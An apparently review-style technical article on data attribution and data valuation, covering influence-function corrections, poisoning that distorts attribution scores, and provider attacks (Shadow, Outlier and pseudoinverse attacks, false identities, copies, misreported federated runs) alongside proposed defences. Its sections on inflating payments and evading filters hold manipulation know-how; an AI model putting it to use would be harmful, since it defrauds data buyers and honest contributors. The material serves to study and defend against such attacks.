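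Dividing by 1 − h corrects the estimated parameters, but the score still uses the chain rule, which treats f as a straight line. This approximation is badly wrong if f is a loss and the parameters move a long way. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) shows that, as leverage approaches 1, the influence function captures a fraction of about 2(1 − h)² of the true change in an example's own loss, and the Newton version about 2(1 − h). In the slope example, removing the tenth example raises its own loss from 0.405 to 40.5, but the influence function predicts a rise of 0.73 and the Newton version 7.29. Computing the loss at the estimated new parameters, as Zou and colleagues do, avoids this error.

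### How well the correction works on real data

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the methods on six classification tasks. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on features from a fixed model or a simple word count.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 | 83.0% |
| CatDog | Photographs of cats or dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 | 80.9% |
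| AutoTruck | Photographs of cars or trucks | 9,600 | 2,048 | 92.7% |
| DogFish | Photographs of dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 98.3% |
| Enron | Spam or genuine email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 96.1% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 40,000 | 512 | 87.7% |

On the first five, they removed groups containing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and retrained each time. Some groups were random, some were clusters of similar examples, and some came from the top of the influence ranking. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled scores closely followed the retrained models, with some visible errors on ESC-50. On CatDog, the ordinary scores also put the groups in the wrong order, because how much they underestimated an effect depended on how the group had been chosen.

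The full IMDB dataset has 78 training examples for every feature, and at that size the two methods nearly agreed. With fewer training examples, the ordinary scores got worse much faster than the other method's.

The poisoning experiment used the car and truck images. The researchers picked a test image at random, gave it the wrong label and added it to the training data, as an attacker might do to make the model misclassify that image. Then they estimated how much removing the planted copy would change the model's output on the same image. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the results of retraining than the ordinary ones, which were usually too small.

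This is good evidence that ignoring leverage can make a poisoned example look less harmful than it is. It is weaker evidence about detection, because the experiment measured the size of the estimates, not how often a detector would catch the image or raise a false alarm, and the planted image was not designed to evade rescaled scores. Rubinstein and Hopkins write that they do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against data poisoning.

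One reason is that example E has an influence score of zero, which stays zero when divided by 1 − 2/3. The rescaled scores for A and C exactly match their true effects after the attack, but the attack has changed those effects, so the ranking stays reversed.

### What the accuracy theorem promises

Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove a limit on how far the rescaled estimate can be from a full Newton step when k examples are removed. The theorem applies to convex losses and needs the following conditions:

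- No example has a leverage close to 1 or an extremely large gradient.
- Different examples mostly constrain the parameters in different directions.
- The measured quantity is not too sensitive to the direction of any one example.
- The number of removed examples k is not too large.

The gap then grows no faster than k². For random data with n examples and d features, with n somewhat larger than d, the estimated gap is small compared with the effect as long as k is much smaller than n/√d. Earlier guarantees for ordinary influence functions required n to be at least about d². The theorem does not bound how far the Newton step is from retraining.

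The follow-up paper *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses a simple case, in which k of n training examples are removed from a logistic regression on d normally distributed features, with both k and d much smaller than √n. For the worst possible choice of k examples, the error of the Newton step grows like (k² + kd)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton step and the ordinary influence function grows like (k² + √k·d^1.5)/n². The Newton step is therefore clearly better when d is much larger than k, but its advantage in these worst-case bounds disappears when k is larger than d. The rescaled influence function is almost as accurate as the Newton step for these worst-case removals. For large random removals, it must also be multiplied by n/(n − k).

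Rubinstein and Hopkins call the worst-case removals adversarial, but their adversary only chooses which examples to delete. The examples are drawn at random, and the results hold with high probability over those draws. A poisoner can write examples that break the conditions of both theorems, for instance by giving one example a leverage close to 1 or making several examples point in the same direction.

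### Splitting the poison defeats the correction

Two examples are enough to violate the condition about different directions. If we replace the tenth example in the slope example with two identical ones at x = 6.36 and y = 0, the pair supplies the same curvature as the original. The slope is therefore still 0.1, and removing both still raises it by 0.9. But each has a leverage of 0.45, and removing just one raises the slope by only 0.082, because the other keeps the slope low. The rescaled score measures this individual effect correctly, but the two scores add up to 0.164, less than a fifth of the pair's true effect.

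Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They show that removing c identical examples, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. The ratio is 11 for the pair in the slope example, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. Effects can also cancel, so removing two examples can change the model less than removing one of them.

A full Newton step for the pair would give the correct answer, but the person tracing the poison would first have to know which examples to remove together. A method that takes less computation is to delete the highest-scoring example, refit the model and score the rest again. In the slope example, deleting one copy raises the rescaled score of the other from 0.082 to 0.818. Hu and colleagues found that repeated scoring captures many interactions that a single ranking misses. Huang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives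 on linear regressions and found that it was the only method to pass all their tests. However, no adversary had tampered with their datasets, and refitting after every deletion takes a lot of computation for a large network.

### Which lessons carry over to neural networks

The results apply most directly to classifiers like the dog and fish one, where developers keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a logistic regression on its outputs, which is a common approach. The inputs to the regression are the network's features, not the pixels. Koh and Liang noted that poisoned images that look normal to a person might still stand out in feature space, and leverage is one way to look for them.

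The same basic mechanism applies when developers train the whole network. If the gradients of the added examples cancel at the trained parameters, the total gradient there stays zero, but the Hessian changes. Any method that uses the Hessian or a substitute for it can therefore give the other examples different scores.

The algebra no longer guarantees that the predictions stay the same, because a new training run may reach a different optimum even if the old solution is still available. An attacker can only hope that the predictions barely change. The theory of Newton steps has the same gap. For networks, Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem shows only that a minimum exists near the estimate, and training might not find it.

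Leverage is also harder to define for a network, because its loss may curve downward in some directions. An example's share of the curvature then need not lie between 0 and 1. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by approximating the network with a logistic regression whose features come from the gradients of the network's output. It starts from the Newton-step formula for logistic regression, which includes the division by one minus leverage. An attacker would then have to control an example's gradient features, which is less direct than choosing x = 9. Rubinstein and Hopkins say that rescaled scores are also efficient to compute for networks of piecewise linear units, but their experiments cover only logistic regression.

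Damping makes the scores less sensitive to added curvature. If the damping constant in the first worked example is 10, A's score goes from −0.033 to −0.025 when the attacker adds E, and C's stays at −0.017, so the ranking does not reverse. TracIn does not use a Hessian, so a version that used only the final checkpoint would give A the same score before and after the attack.

A method that ignores curvature keeps its scores stable, but it also misses real changes. Retraining shows that E reduced A's effect from 0.4 to 0.08, yet under such a method A's owner would still be paid for the larger effect. An attacker who can influence the gradients or the checkpoints could also still manipulate the scores, because that attack does not need the Hessian.

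## Data providers who raise their own scores

A data provider can change the gradients of its own examples by altering the examples before selling them. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) developed two ways to do this for profit. Both rely on a hypothetical market that runs in rounds, so the provider can study one model before supplying data for the next.

### A payment rule with no ceiling

The provider wants a larger compensation share. If P is the set of examples it supplies, Q is the number of test examples and T(q) is the set of k training examples with the highest scores for test example q, then

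compensation share of P = (1/kQ) Σ_q (number of examples in both P and T(q)).

If scores were unrelated to who supplied the data, a provider with 1% of the training examples would expect about 1% of the payment. But the rule does not limit how often one example can be paid. With k paid places per test example, a training example that takes a place for every test example earns 1/k of the payment, so k such examples would earn all of it. If k is 100 and there are 10,000 training examples, 1% of the data could take the entire payment. The most profitable examples are therefore those that score highly for many test examples.

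### What one model reveals about the next

The provider has to plan its changes using models other than the one that will determine its pay. This works only if scores carry over between models trained on mostly the same data. Wang and colleagues support that assumption with a theorem showing that changing m of the n training examples shifts the influence scores of the other examples by an amount of order m/n. The theorem uses a Hessian averaged over the training examples, so that scores do not shrink as the dataset grows.

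The result needs some quantities to stay bounded. The following conditions are enough:

- No example's gradient is longer than G.
- No example's Hessian is larger than M, or changes by more than ρ for each unit that the parameters move.
- The average loss has a curvature of at least μ in every direction, where μ is greater than zero, both before and after the change.

The average gradient is zero at the old optimum, and replacing m examples changes it there by at most 2mG/n. Because the loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction, the new optimum is at most 2mG/(nμ) from the old one. The gradients of the unchanged examples shift by at most M times that distance. The average Hessian shifts by at most 2mM/n from replacing the examples, plus ρ · 2mG/(nμ) from the change in parameters. Its inverse shifts by at most that total divided by μ². All three factors in the influence formula therefore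 change by at most order m/n, and so does their product.

This stability helps the attacker, because most of the competing scores should stay about where they were if the developer replaces 1% of a large dataset. The theorem does not limit the scores of the altered examples, whose gradients can change by up to 2G no matter how large the dataset is.

The bound divides by μ², though, so it is very loose when the loss is nearly flat in some direction. This is often the case in neural networks, where the damping term may be all that keeps μ above zero. For such models, the theorem is a reason to expect scores to carry over, but experiments are needed to check whether they do.

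### The Shadow Attack

The Shadow Attack is for a provider who knows the general distribution of the data and how the developer trains. It borrows a technique from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a model's training data included a particular record. The provider gathers data resembling the developer's and trains several stand-in models, known as shadow models. It then looks for a small change δ to each of its examples (x, y) that solves

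maximise the average of score_s(x + δ, y; q) over shadow models s and stand-in test examples q, with δ no larger than ε.

Averaging over several models favours changes that do not depend on the quirks of one training run. To make the search practical, the attacker optimises a simplified attribution score instead of reproducing the developer's full calculation.

Logistic regression shows what the search would find. If the simplified score leaves out the inverse Hessian, the score of training example i on the loss for test example q is

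(pᵢ − yᵢ)(p_q − y_q) xᵢᵀx_q.

The provider can raise this by making the model less confident about the training example's correct label, which enlarges the first factor, or by bringing the training input's direction closer to that of test inputs of the same class, which enlarges the last. These aims can conflict, since an example that closely resembles its class is usually easy to classify. The conflict is weaker for neural networks, because a change too small for a person to notice can greatly reduce a network's confidence.

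### The Outlier Attack

The Outlier Attack needs less knowledge. The provider submits inputs to the previous round's model, observes its predictions and alters the examples it plans to sell until the model predicts their labels poorly. It can do this by trying small changes one at a time and keeping those that reduce the model's confidence in the correct label. The results are adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Attackers usually feed them to a finished model, but this provider sells them, correctly labeled, as training data.

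The attack exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to give outliers high scores. If a logistic regression gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.98, the residual has magnitude 0.02. If the altered version gets a probability of only 0.1, the residual has magnitude 0.9, so for an input of about the same length the gradient is about 45 times as long. If nothing else changed, every score the example receives would grow by the same factor.

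An outlier's score can also rise because of its gradient's direction, if the other data barely constrain the parameters in that direction. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) explains that removing such an example affects many test examples, while removing a typical example mostly affects test examples similar to it. Under the top-k payment rule, the provider of such an outlier can earn money from many lists.

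People who use influence functions for explanation had already seen this tendency. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares the ten training images that two methods rank as most influential for a test image. Influence functions often returned images that were atypical or that the model fitted badly, while a method that uses only gradient directions returned images that looked similar to the test image.

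The new model will train on the altered examples, and if it learns to fit them confidently, their gradients shrink and the provider loses the advantage. The attack works best when the altered examples are too few to move the model far, and when early stopping or a penalty on large parameters keeps the model from fitting every example.

### What the attacks earned

In tests on image classification and text generation, the Shadow Attack raised the provider's compensation share to at least 200% of its original level, and the Outlier Attack raised it to between 185% and 643%. These percentages are ratios of the new share to the old one, so 200% means that the share doubled, although Wang and colleagues describe them as the size of the increase.

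Two of the Shadow Attack's ratios do not quite match the shares printed beside them:

| Share before | Share after | Printed ratio | Ratio of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0098 | 0.0477 | 456.1% | 487% |
| 0.0095 | 0.0213 | 217.3% | 224% |

The discrepancies do not affect the conclusion. In the first case, a provider entitled to about 1% of the money would receive nearly 5%. The Outlier Attack's best result, a more than sixfold increase, is more worrying because a provider needs less knowledge to carry out that attack.

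An attacker who understands the subject well may not need an optimiser. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026), a student project, found that simple strategies built on chords, recurring motifs and arpeggios could manipulate the scores of training examples in models that generate music as sequences of notes. Such changes would probably be harder to spot than random errors, because they use ordinary parts of music.

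### Higher scores or larger effects?

Because compensation share depends entirely on the scores, a rise in share does not show whether the altered examples had larger effects on the model or only scored higher. Testing this would require training models with and without the altered examples, doing the same for the honest originals, and comparing the differences with the scores.

The Shadow Attack probably both increases an example's true influence and exploits errors in the estimate. Training on an example that the model predicts poorly changes the parameters more, so a perfect estimator might also rank it higher, and a more accurate attribution method would then still give the attacker a higher score. But the attack optimises the estimator's formula, and the change that most increases the formula's output may exploit its errors.

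Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, provide some evidence from retraining. They studied a market that values data by label memorization, which measures how much an example affects the model's answer on that same example. For a training example (x, y), it is

P(model predicts y for x, trained with the example) − P(model predicts y for x, trained without it).

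The score is close to 0 for a typical image, because the model can learn to classify it correctly from similar images. The score is close to 1 for an image that the model classifies correctly only if it was trained on that image.

Their most effective attack treats an image as a matrix and replaces it with its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse that exists for every matrix. The seller rescales the result to make a valid image and keeps the original label. The calculation uses only the image, so the seller does not need to query the model or know the market's valuation method.

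Do and colleagues trained 100 models for each scoring run to measure label memorization directly. The table gives their results for VGG-11, a convolutional network, on MNIST, SVHN (street-view photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The last three columns show how much the attack raised the average score of the altered images.

| Dataset | Score of unaltered images | 10 images altered | 100 images altered | 1,000 images altered |
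|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | +0.62 | +0.36 | +0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | +0.58 | +0.45 | +0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | +0.43 | +0.23 | +0.09 |

These scores come from retraining, so estimator error cannot explain the increase. The attack changed how the examples affected the model. The advantage shrinks as the attacker alters more images, perhaps because altered images resemble one another and the model can learn the label of one from the rest.

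The larger effects did not make the data more useful. Do and colleagues measured test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, another convolutional network. Accuracy went from 78.9% to 79.1% with ten altered images, from 79.6% to 78.3% with 100, and from 78.8% to 77.9% with 1,000 (2% of the training data). The developer would have paid more for images that did not measurably improve accuracy, and a check of test accuracy would probably have missed the attack.

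Do and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they interpret as showing that data sellers can manipulate any sufficiently accurate learning algorithm. The proof constructs one algorithm that has low memorization scores but sometimes makes large errors. This does not show that every accurate algorithm must memorize some new example, so the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments.

These results resolve only part of the question about Wang and colleagues' attacks. Label memorization concerns an example's effect on itself, while their market pays for effects on test examples. The pseudoinverse also produces strange-looking images, which would break their rule that a provider may make only small changes. Do and colleagues tried small changes with DeepFool, an algorithm that pushes each image just past the point where the classifier changes its answer, but the scores hardly moved in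 most of their tests. Such images may be easy for a retrained model to learn. The Outlier Attack may succeed where DeepFool failed because it makes examples that are harder to learn, or because top-k payments reward effects that memorization scores don't measure.

### Filtering out the outliers

If attacks work by creating outliers, the developer could remove outliers before calculating any payments. This should catch the pseudoinverse images, which look nothing like photographs. Do and colleagues object that manual inspection does not scale, though a developer could automate a check for images this odd. They also object that images which seem meaningless to people can still help a model learn.

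Small changes are harder to filter out, because an adversarial example may look ordinary and carry the correct label. The examples that are hard for a model also include genuine rare cases, such as an unusual disease or an uncommon dialect, and these can be the most valuable data in the set. A filter strict enough to stop the attack could also reject these cases, so the developer would not pay for them.

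*Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Decentralized Gradient Marketplaces* (2025) reports both false alarms and missed attacks in markets where sellers supply gradients instead of raw data. Some honest sellers add noise to protect privacy, and filters that measure distance from the other gradients wrongly flag that noise as contamination. Sellers who plant backdoors can keep their gradients similar enough to the rest to pass the filter and collect rewards.

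The developer might also consider who supplied the data. *ANML* (2026) suggests using a contributor's verification status and track record, because filters based only on gradients cannot measure differences in quality among legitimate contributors. This would make it harder for an unknown seller to submit poisoned data. It offers less protection against Wang and colleagues' provider, who takes part in successive rounds and could build a good reputation before altering anything.

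### Taking gradient size out of the score

Another response is to change the attribution method so that large gradients no longer produce large scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey that gradient sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, so a few examples can dominate the results. RelatIF, one remedy, divides an example's influence score by the size of the parameter change that removing the example would cause. This lowers the scores of examples that affect the model broadly and favours those whose effect is specific to the test example. Gradient cosine similarity drops the Hessian and compares only the directions of the training and test gradients.

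In logistic regression, dividing the gradient (p − y)x by its length removes the size of the residual, leaving only its sign and the direction of x. The increase in the example's residual from 0.02 to 0.9 would then not raise its score, so this part of the Outlier Attack would fail.

Sindlinger and colleagues normalised gradients in this way to stop outliers from dominating the rankings in their study of language models. Nobody had manipulated their training data, so the study does not show how well the correction works against someone who expects it.

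A provider who expects scores to be normalised can change the direction of a training input instead of its magnitude. If a typical test input points along (1, 0), changing a training input from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5) raises its cosine similarity with the test input from 0.71 to 0.89. The provider could also rerun the Shadow Attack with the normalised score as its objective. This may be easier with neural networks, since small changes to an image can also alter the direction of its gradient.

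Normalisation also changes what the developer is paying for. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that gradient size has a significant effect on training. A score that ignores gradient size may give better explanations, but it no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect, and a provider whose rare examples contributed a lot to the model's training could be underpaid.

### Keeping the test set secret

Developers can also try to hide the information that attackers need. *SecDVA* (2026), a system for valuing data before a sale, keeps the seller's data, the buyer's test set and the model private, partly because disclosing any of them could let someone inflate the valuation. For example, a seller who knew the exact test examples could tailor its data to them.

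Keeping the test set secret would not stop either of Wang and colleagues' attacks, because their data provider never sees the developer's test set. The Shadow Attack needs only a substitute for the test set, drawn from a similar distribution, and the Outlier Attack makes examples that are hard for the model in general. Limiting queries would hinder the Outlier Attack but not the Shadow Attack. Changing the test set between rounds would not help much if the new examples came from the same distribution.

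*ZK-Value* (2026) lets a market operator prove cryptographically that it calculated the scores correctly from data the parties had committed to in advance, without revealing the data. The operator could not then favour one seller by changing the calculation. But a seller who altered its examples before committing to them would still receive a valid proof that its inflated score was calculated correctly.

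*FedMark-FM* (2026) adds hidden safety probes to a market for adapters, which are small sets of weights that customise a large model. Sellers lose money if their adapters fail the probes or look manipulated. The paper also gives bounds on when common manipulations stop being profitable. The probes may work better against harmful adapters than they would against correctly labelled images that barely change the model's behaviour.

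### Changing what the developer pays for

The top-k rule creates part of the incentive to cheat. Suppose four training examples, each from a different provider, have scores of 10, 9, 8 and 1 for a test example, and the developer pays equally for the top two. The third provider earns nothing, but if it raises its score from 8 to 9.1, it moves into second place and earns half the money. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* mentions that marketplaces might use a similar cutoff to admit or remove suppliers.

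Paying in proportion to the scores would remove the cutoff. The third provider would start with 8/28 of the money, or 29%, and the same small increase would raise its share to only 31%. But proportional payment rewards an extreme score more. If the provider raised its score to 80, it would receive 80% of the money, compared with half under the top-two rule. The developer has to choose which kind of manipulation to make less profitable.

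Proportional payment also depends more heavily on the choice of attribution method. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on models that generate music, treating each creator's whole catalogue as a unit. Two methods could rank creators similarly but give them scores that differed by orders of magnitude.

They propose a contract that combines a fixed fee with a royalty. If f is the fee, ρ the royalty rate, â the catalogue's measured contribution and π the revenue, the creator receives

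f + ρ · â · π.

The royalty rate should depend on how informative the scores are. Zhang and colleagues define informativeness as the slope of the line that best predicts the true contribution from the measured one. They then choose the rate that best balances making payments follow true contributions with sparing creators from volatile income. This rate is the informativeness divided by the creator's risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1.

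Each creator's informativeness to a model that generates audio was estimated by removing one of 22 catalogues at a time. The estimate was negative for six creators with EK-FAC and for three with D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK for diffusion models. The scores were so noisy that a fixed fee was the better contract for nearly all the creators.

A fixed fee is also a good defence. A creator who inflates â gains ρ · π times the increase, which is zero when the royalty rate is zero. However, the payment then no longer depends on how much the data helped.

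More accurate attribution would justify higher royalties under this scheme, which would increase the reward for manipulating the scores. The contract treats errors in the scores as noise, and a developer who tested how informative the scores are only on catalogues from honest creators could set the royalty too high for creators willing to cheat. Before raising the rate, the developer would need to know how much a creator could deliberately raise the score.

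The developer could instead pay each provider for its total value, measured by how much worse the model performs on held-out data when trained without any of that provider's data. This takes a set of training runs per provider instead of per example, which is practical with 22 catalogues but not with thousands of sellers. Paying this way would also have given Do and colleagues' sellers no reason to alter their images, since the alterations did not improve test accuracy.

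Noise limits this approach too. In the ResNet-18 test with 1,000 altered images, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, not far above the variation of about half a point between runs. A developer could not reliably price a small provider's data from differences that small. Providers could also manipulate their totals by copying data or splitting it between several identities. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of attack.

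## Copies, split identities and false reports of value

A provider can also raise its pay without altering any examples, by submitting copies of its data, splitting the data among several identities or, in federated learning, misreporting how much its data help. Most research on these strategies concerns Data Shapley and related values, because researchers often propose basing payment on them.

### One dataset under two names

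Suppose provider A holds two training examples and provider B holds one, and all three are equally useful. A model trained on any one of them earns $60, on any two $80, and on all three $90. The group Shapley value treats each provider as a single player and averages what that provider adds over the orders in which the providers could join. If A joins first, it adds $80. If A joins after B, it adds $90 − $60 = $30. A receives the average, $55, and B receives the remaining $35.

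Now A registers a second name and puts one example under each. The market treats the three names as interchangeable players and pays each $30. A collects $60 and B's payment falls to $30, although the pooled data and the model have not changed.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack. Let U(s) be the expected worth of a model trained on s examples drawn at random. They prove that splitting a group raises its expected total payment if

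U(s+3) − 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) − U(s) > 0.

This holds when each extra example helps less than the one before and the drop in benefit from one example to the next gets smaller, as on many learning curves. In the example above, the left side is 90 − 240 + 180 − 0 = 30, and A's gain of $5 is one sixth of that.

Splitting can also raise a provider's payment when data are useful only in combination. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* considers n providers whose data are worthless unless everyone takes part, so each earns 1/n of the value. A provider that splits its data among k names, all of them essential, multiplies its payment by nk/(n + k − 1). With two providers and two names, its share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The multiplier approaches k as the number of providers grows.

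The paper uses the two-provider case to prove that no rule can pay every reported name its exact Shapley value and make splitting unprofitable in every market. A registration fee would limit the damage from splitting, since each extra name earns less than the last.

### Adding up the values of individual examples

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for every example and pay each group the sum. They begin with group versions of the four standard Shapley axioms:

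- A group whose examples never affect the model's performance gets nothing.
- Two groups whose examples match one for one in their effects get the same amount.
- If the performance measure is a weighted sum of other measures, each group's value is the same weighted sum.
- The values of all the groups add up to the value of the full model.

They then add a fifth axiom, faithfulness. A group's value must stay the same however the rest of the data are divided into groups.

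Only the sum of individual values satisfies all five. If every example is in its own group, the standard axioms give each one its ordinary Shapley value. If one provider's examples are then merged into a single group, faithfulness keeps everyone else's value the same. The total is also unchanged, so the merged group must receive what is left, which is the sum of its members' values. Faithfulness then extends the result to every other way of grouping the remaining data.

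In the dollar example, each training example is worth $30, so A earns $60 whether or not it splits. The rule removes A's incentive to split by paying A the higher amount from the start, and B gets $30 instead of $35 even if A is honest.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 30 logo images from each of four brands and then dividing the credit for newly generated logos. When they split Google's and Sprite's sets into groups of 20 and 10 images, the group Shapley value gave both brands a larger total share, while the summed values stayed stable. Under the group Shapley value, Google and Sprite even received more credit than Vodafone for images generated from a request for a Vodafone logo.

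Estimating each example's value separately takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues estimate the sum of the group's values directly. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of n examples, the number of model evaluations then grows roughly in proportion to n instead of n², provided the model's performance is stable under small changes to the data. That is still too many evaluations for a large network if each one requires a training run.

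### Copies

Summing individual values does not stop a contributor from gaining by copying examples. Suppose A submits one of its examples twice. The copy does not improve the model, which still earns $90, but A's total rises from $60 to $64.17 and B's falls to $25.83. When examples join in random order, the copy makes it more likely that B's example joins when there is less value left to add.

Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before the valuation. They say that stopping copying in general while keeping the protection against splitting remains an open problem. Leave-one-out values and the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset of the other players equal weight, can discourage providers from copying their own data when extra data have diminishing returns. But neither stops someone with no original data from copying other people's.

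*Quotient Semivalues* instead makes a group of copies count as one player. The market pays providers in four steps:

1. It compares the submitted examples, for instance by their file hashes or the similarity of their embeddings, and links those that appear to be the same.
2. It puts linked examples into a cluster, including examples linked only through a chain of others.
3. It replaces each cluster with a representative, such as a single copy.
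4. It calculates a value for each cluster and divides that value among the names in the cluster.

The value can be any semivalue, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value. A semivalue is a weighted average of marginal contributions whose weights depend only on the size of the subset. A provider gains nothing from a manipulation that leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and does not increase the provider's combined share of any cluster. For example, if the market links A's copy to the original, three clusters remain and A earns $60 again.

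When the market recognises copies imperfectly, the paper limits the gain to the sum of four terms:

- the extra share of existing clusters that the provider obtains by adding names
- the value of copies that end up in new clusters
- the change in the value of the provider's existing clusters
- the estimation error, which is 2Kη if there are K clusters and each estimate is wrong by at most η.

This bound does not cover attacks that merge several of the provider's own clusters.

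In the main experiment, eight providers each had 60 synthetic examples, and the market trained logistic regressions. The table shows the dishonest provider's payment divided by what it would have earned honestly.

| Strategy | No clustering | Similar examples clustered | Clustered by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three names, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
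| Near-copies under extra names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering similar examples made copying unprofitable but had no effect on splitting without copying, because the examples under different names did not resemble each other. Only perfect knowledge of who owned the data stopped it. A real market would need evidence of ownership, such as linked accounts, licences or identity checks. It could instead cluster the copies and then add up the values of each provider's clusters, as Lee and colleagues add up the values of examples. Dividing a fixed set of clusters among several names would then leave the total unchanged.

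Clustering too loosely can be worse than not clustering. When the market linked examples with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, the provider with three names earned 1.84 times its honest payment, compared with 1.60 times without clustering. The market had merged data from different providers and divided each cluster's value equally among the names in it, so a provider with three of the four names in a cluster would take three quarters of that cluster's value. In a test with near-copies, the researchers added false links between 20% of unrelated pairs. There, sharing each cluster's value in proportion to the number of distinct examples each name supplied reduced the provider's earnings from 1.80 to 1.38 times its honest payment.

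The right threshold also depends on the data. Thresholds of 0.90 and above worked for CIFAR-10 photographs. For news articles, thresholds of 0.90 and below worked, but at 0.95 near-copies earned 1.78 times the honest payment. On STL-10, another set of photographs, which the paper used to test its method for choosing a threshold, near-copies earned nothing extra without a defence, but a threshold of 0.65 let them double the provider's payment. Without a defence, near-copies earned little on CIFAR-10 as well, only 7% extra, so the case for clustering is stronger for text than for photographs.

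### False reports in federated learning

In federated learning, the server cannot see the clients' data, so it values the data by having the clients train extra models on selected subsets. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client can cheat in these extra runs without affecting the finished model.

Leave-one-out valuation is the easiest to cheat. When the server requests a model trained without one block of a client's data, the client can poison the blocks it still supplies to make the missing block look indispensable.

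The same approach works on any value that is linear in model performance, including Shapley and Banzhaf values. Such a value has the form

value = Σ β(S) · v(S), over all subsets S of the data,

where v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S and β(S) is a fixed weight. If β(S) is positive for the client, it gains when that model performs well, so it may secretly train on its full dataset instead of the part the server asked for. If β(S) is negative, the client poisons its data. The attack also avoids changes that would raise the other clients' values.

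Zheng and colleagues simulated three clients in 90 runs. The clients held rental records from different regions, different facts about the same bank customers, or health records in which both the patients and some of the measurements differed. The table shows how much the attack raised the dishonest client's value. Beta Shapley is a variant of the Shapley value that weights some subset sizes more than others.

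| Valuation method | Rental records | Bank customers | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large partly because the honest values were close to zero. For the rental records, the value rose by 1.99 from about 0.004. Zheng and colleagues describe the increase as four orders of magnitude, but a 53,265% increase is a factor of about 534, which is less than three orders of magnitude.

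Their alternative, Truth-Shapley, treats each client as a single player and calculates its total only from models trained on complete datasets, so a client cannot change its total by lying in a run that uses only part of its data. A further Shapley calculation divides the total among the client's blocks. Zheng and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the best strategy if each client believes that its real dataset is the best one it could submit for any of these runs. A client that expected extra copies to improve a model's performance would violate this assumption. The zeros in the table follow from the design, which left the simulated attack nothing to exploit. They do not show how Truth-Shapley would fare against an adaptive attack.

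The defences against splitting and false reporting also conflict. Truth-Shapley calculates a client's total the same way the group Shapley value does, so a client may gain by registering under several names. Adding up the values of individual blocks would prevent that, but this sum is the same Shapley value that Zheng and colleagues inflated by 106% to 210%. A developer that holds all the data can use the sum safely because it does the retraining itself. A federated server would need to check identities instead.

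### Rewards for honest data and honest prices

Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, reward honest data by testing it on a validation set T that the providers never see. The value of a dataset D is

v(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T),

which measures how much better a Bayesian model predicts T after learning from D.

A provider does not gain by submitting copies, as a coin example shows. Suppose T is one future flip, every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand, and the provider has seen one head. The model then gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the provider's expected value is 2/3 · log(4/3) + 1/3 · log(2/3) = 0.057. If the provider submits the same flip three times, the model raises the probability to 4/5 and the expected value falls to 0.008. The copies make the model overconfident, and the extra loss if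 the flip is tails outweighs the extra gain if it is heads.

Sim and colleagues prove that semivalues based on this measure preserve the incentive to be honest. A provider's marginal contribution is the value of a coalition with its data minus the value without it, and the provider can affect only the first value. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody expects to gain by being the only one to lie. The proof requires everyone to share the same model and prior, and T must come from the distribution the model describes. It also assumes that each provider submits one dataset under one name, so it covers copying but not false names.

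In the experiments, one of three providers tried five dishonest strategies, including submitting three copies of its data. Honest data earned the highest Shapley value on every dataset. But with enough noise added to the validation set, the provider could earn a higher value by withholding or adding noise to its own data than by being honest.

Capping rewards to fit a budget can remove a data provider's incentive not to submit duplicated data. In a test with a cap of 0.06, the provider reached the cap with either honest or copied data, so both earned the same reward.

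Sellers may also lie about what their data cost them. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies a market in which the platform uses reported costs to decide how much data to take from each seller. It shows that both leave-one-out and Shapley payments reward sellers for misreporting those costs.

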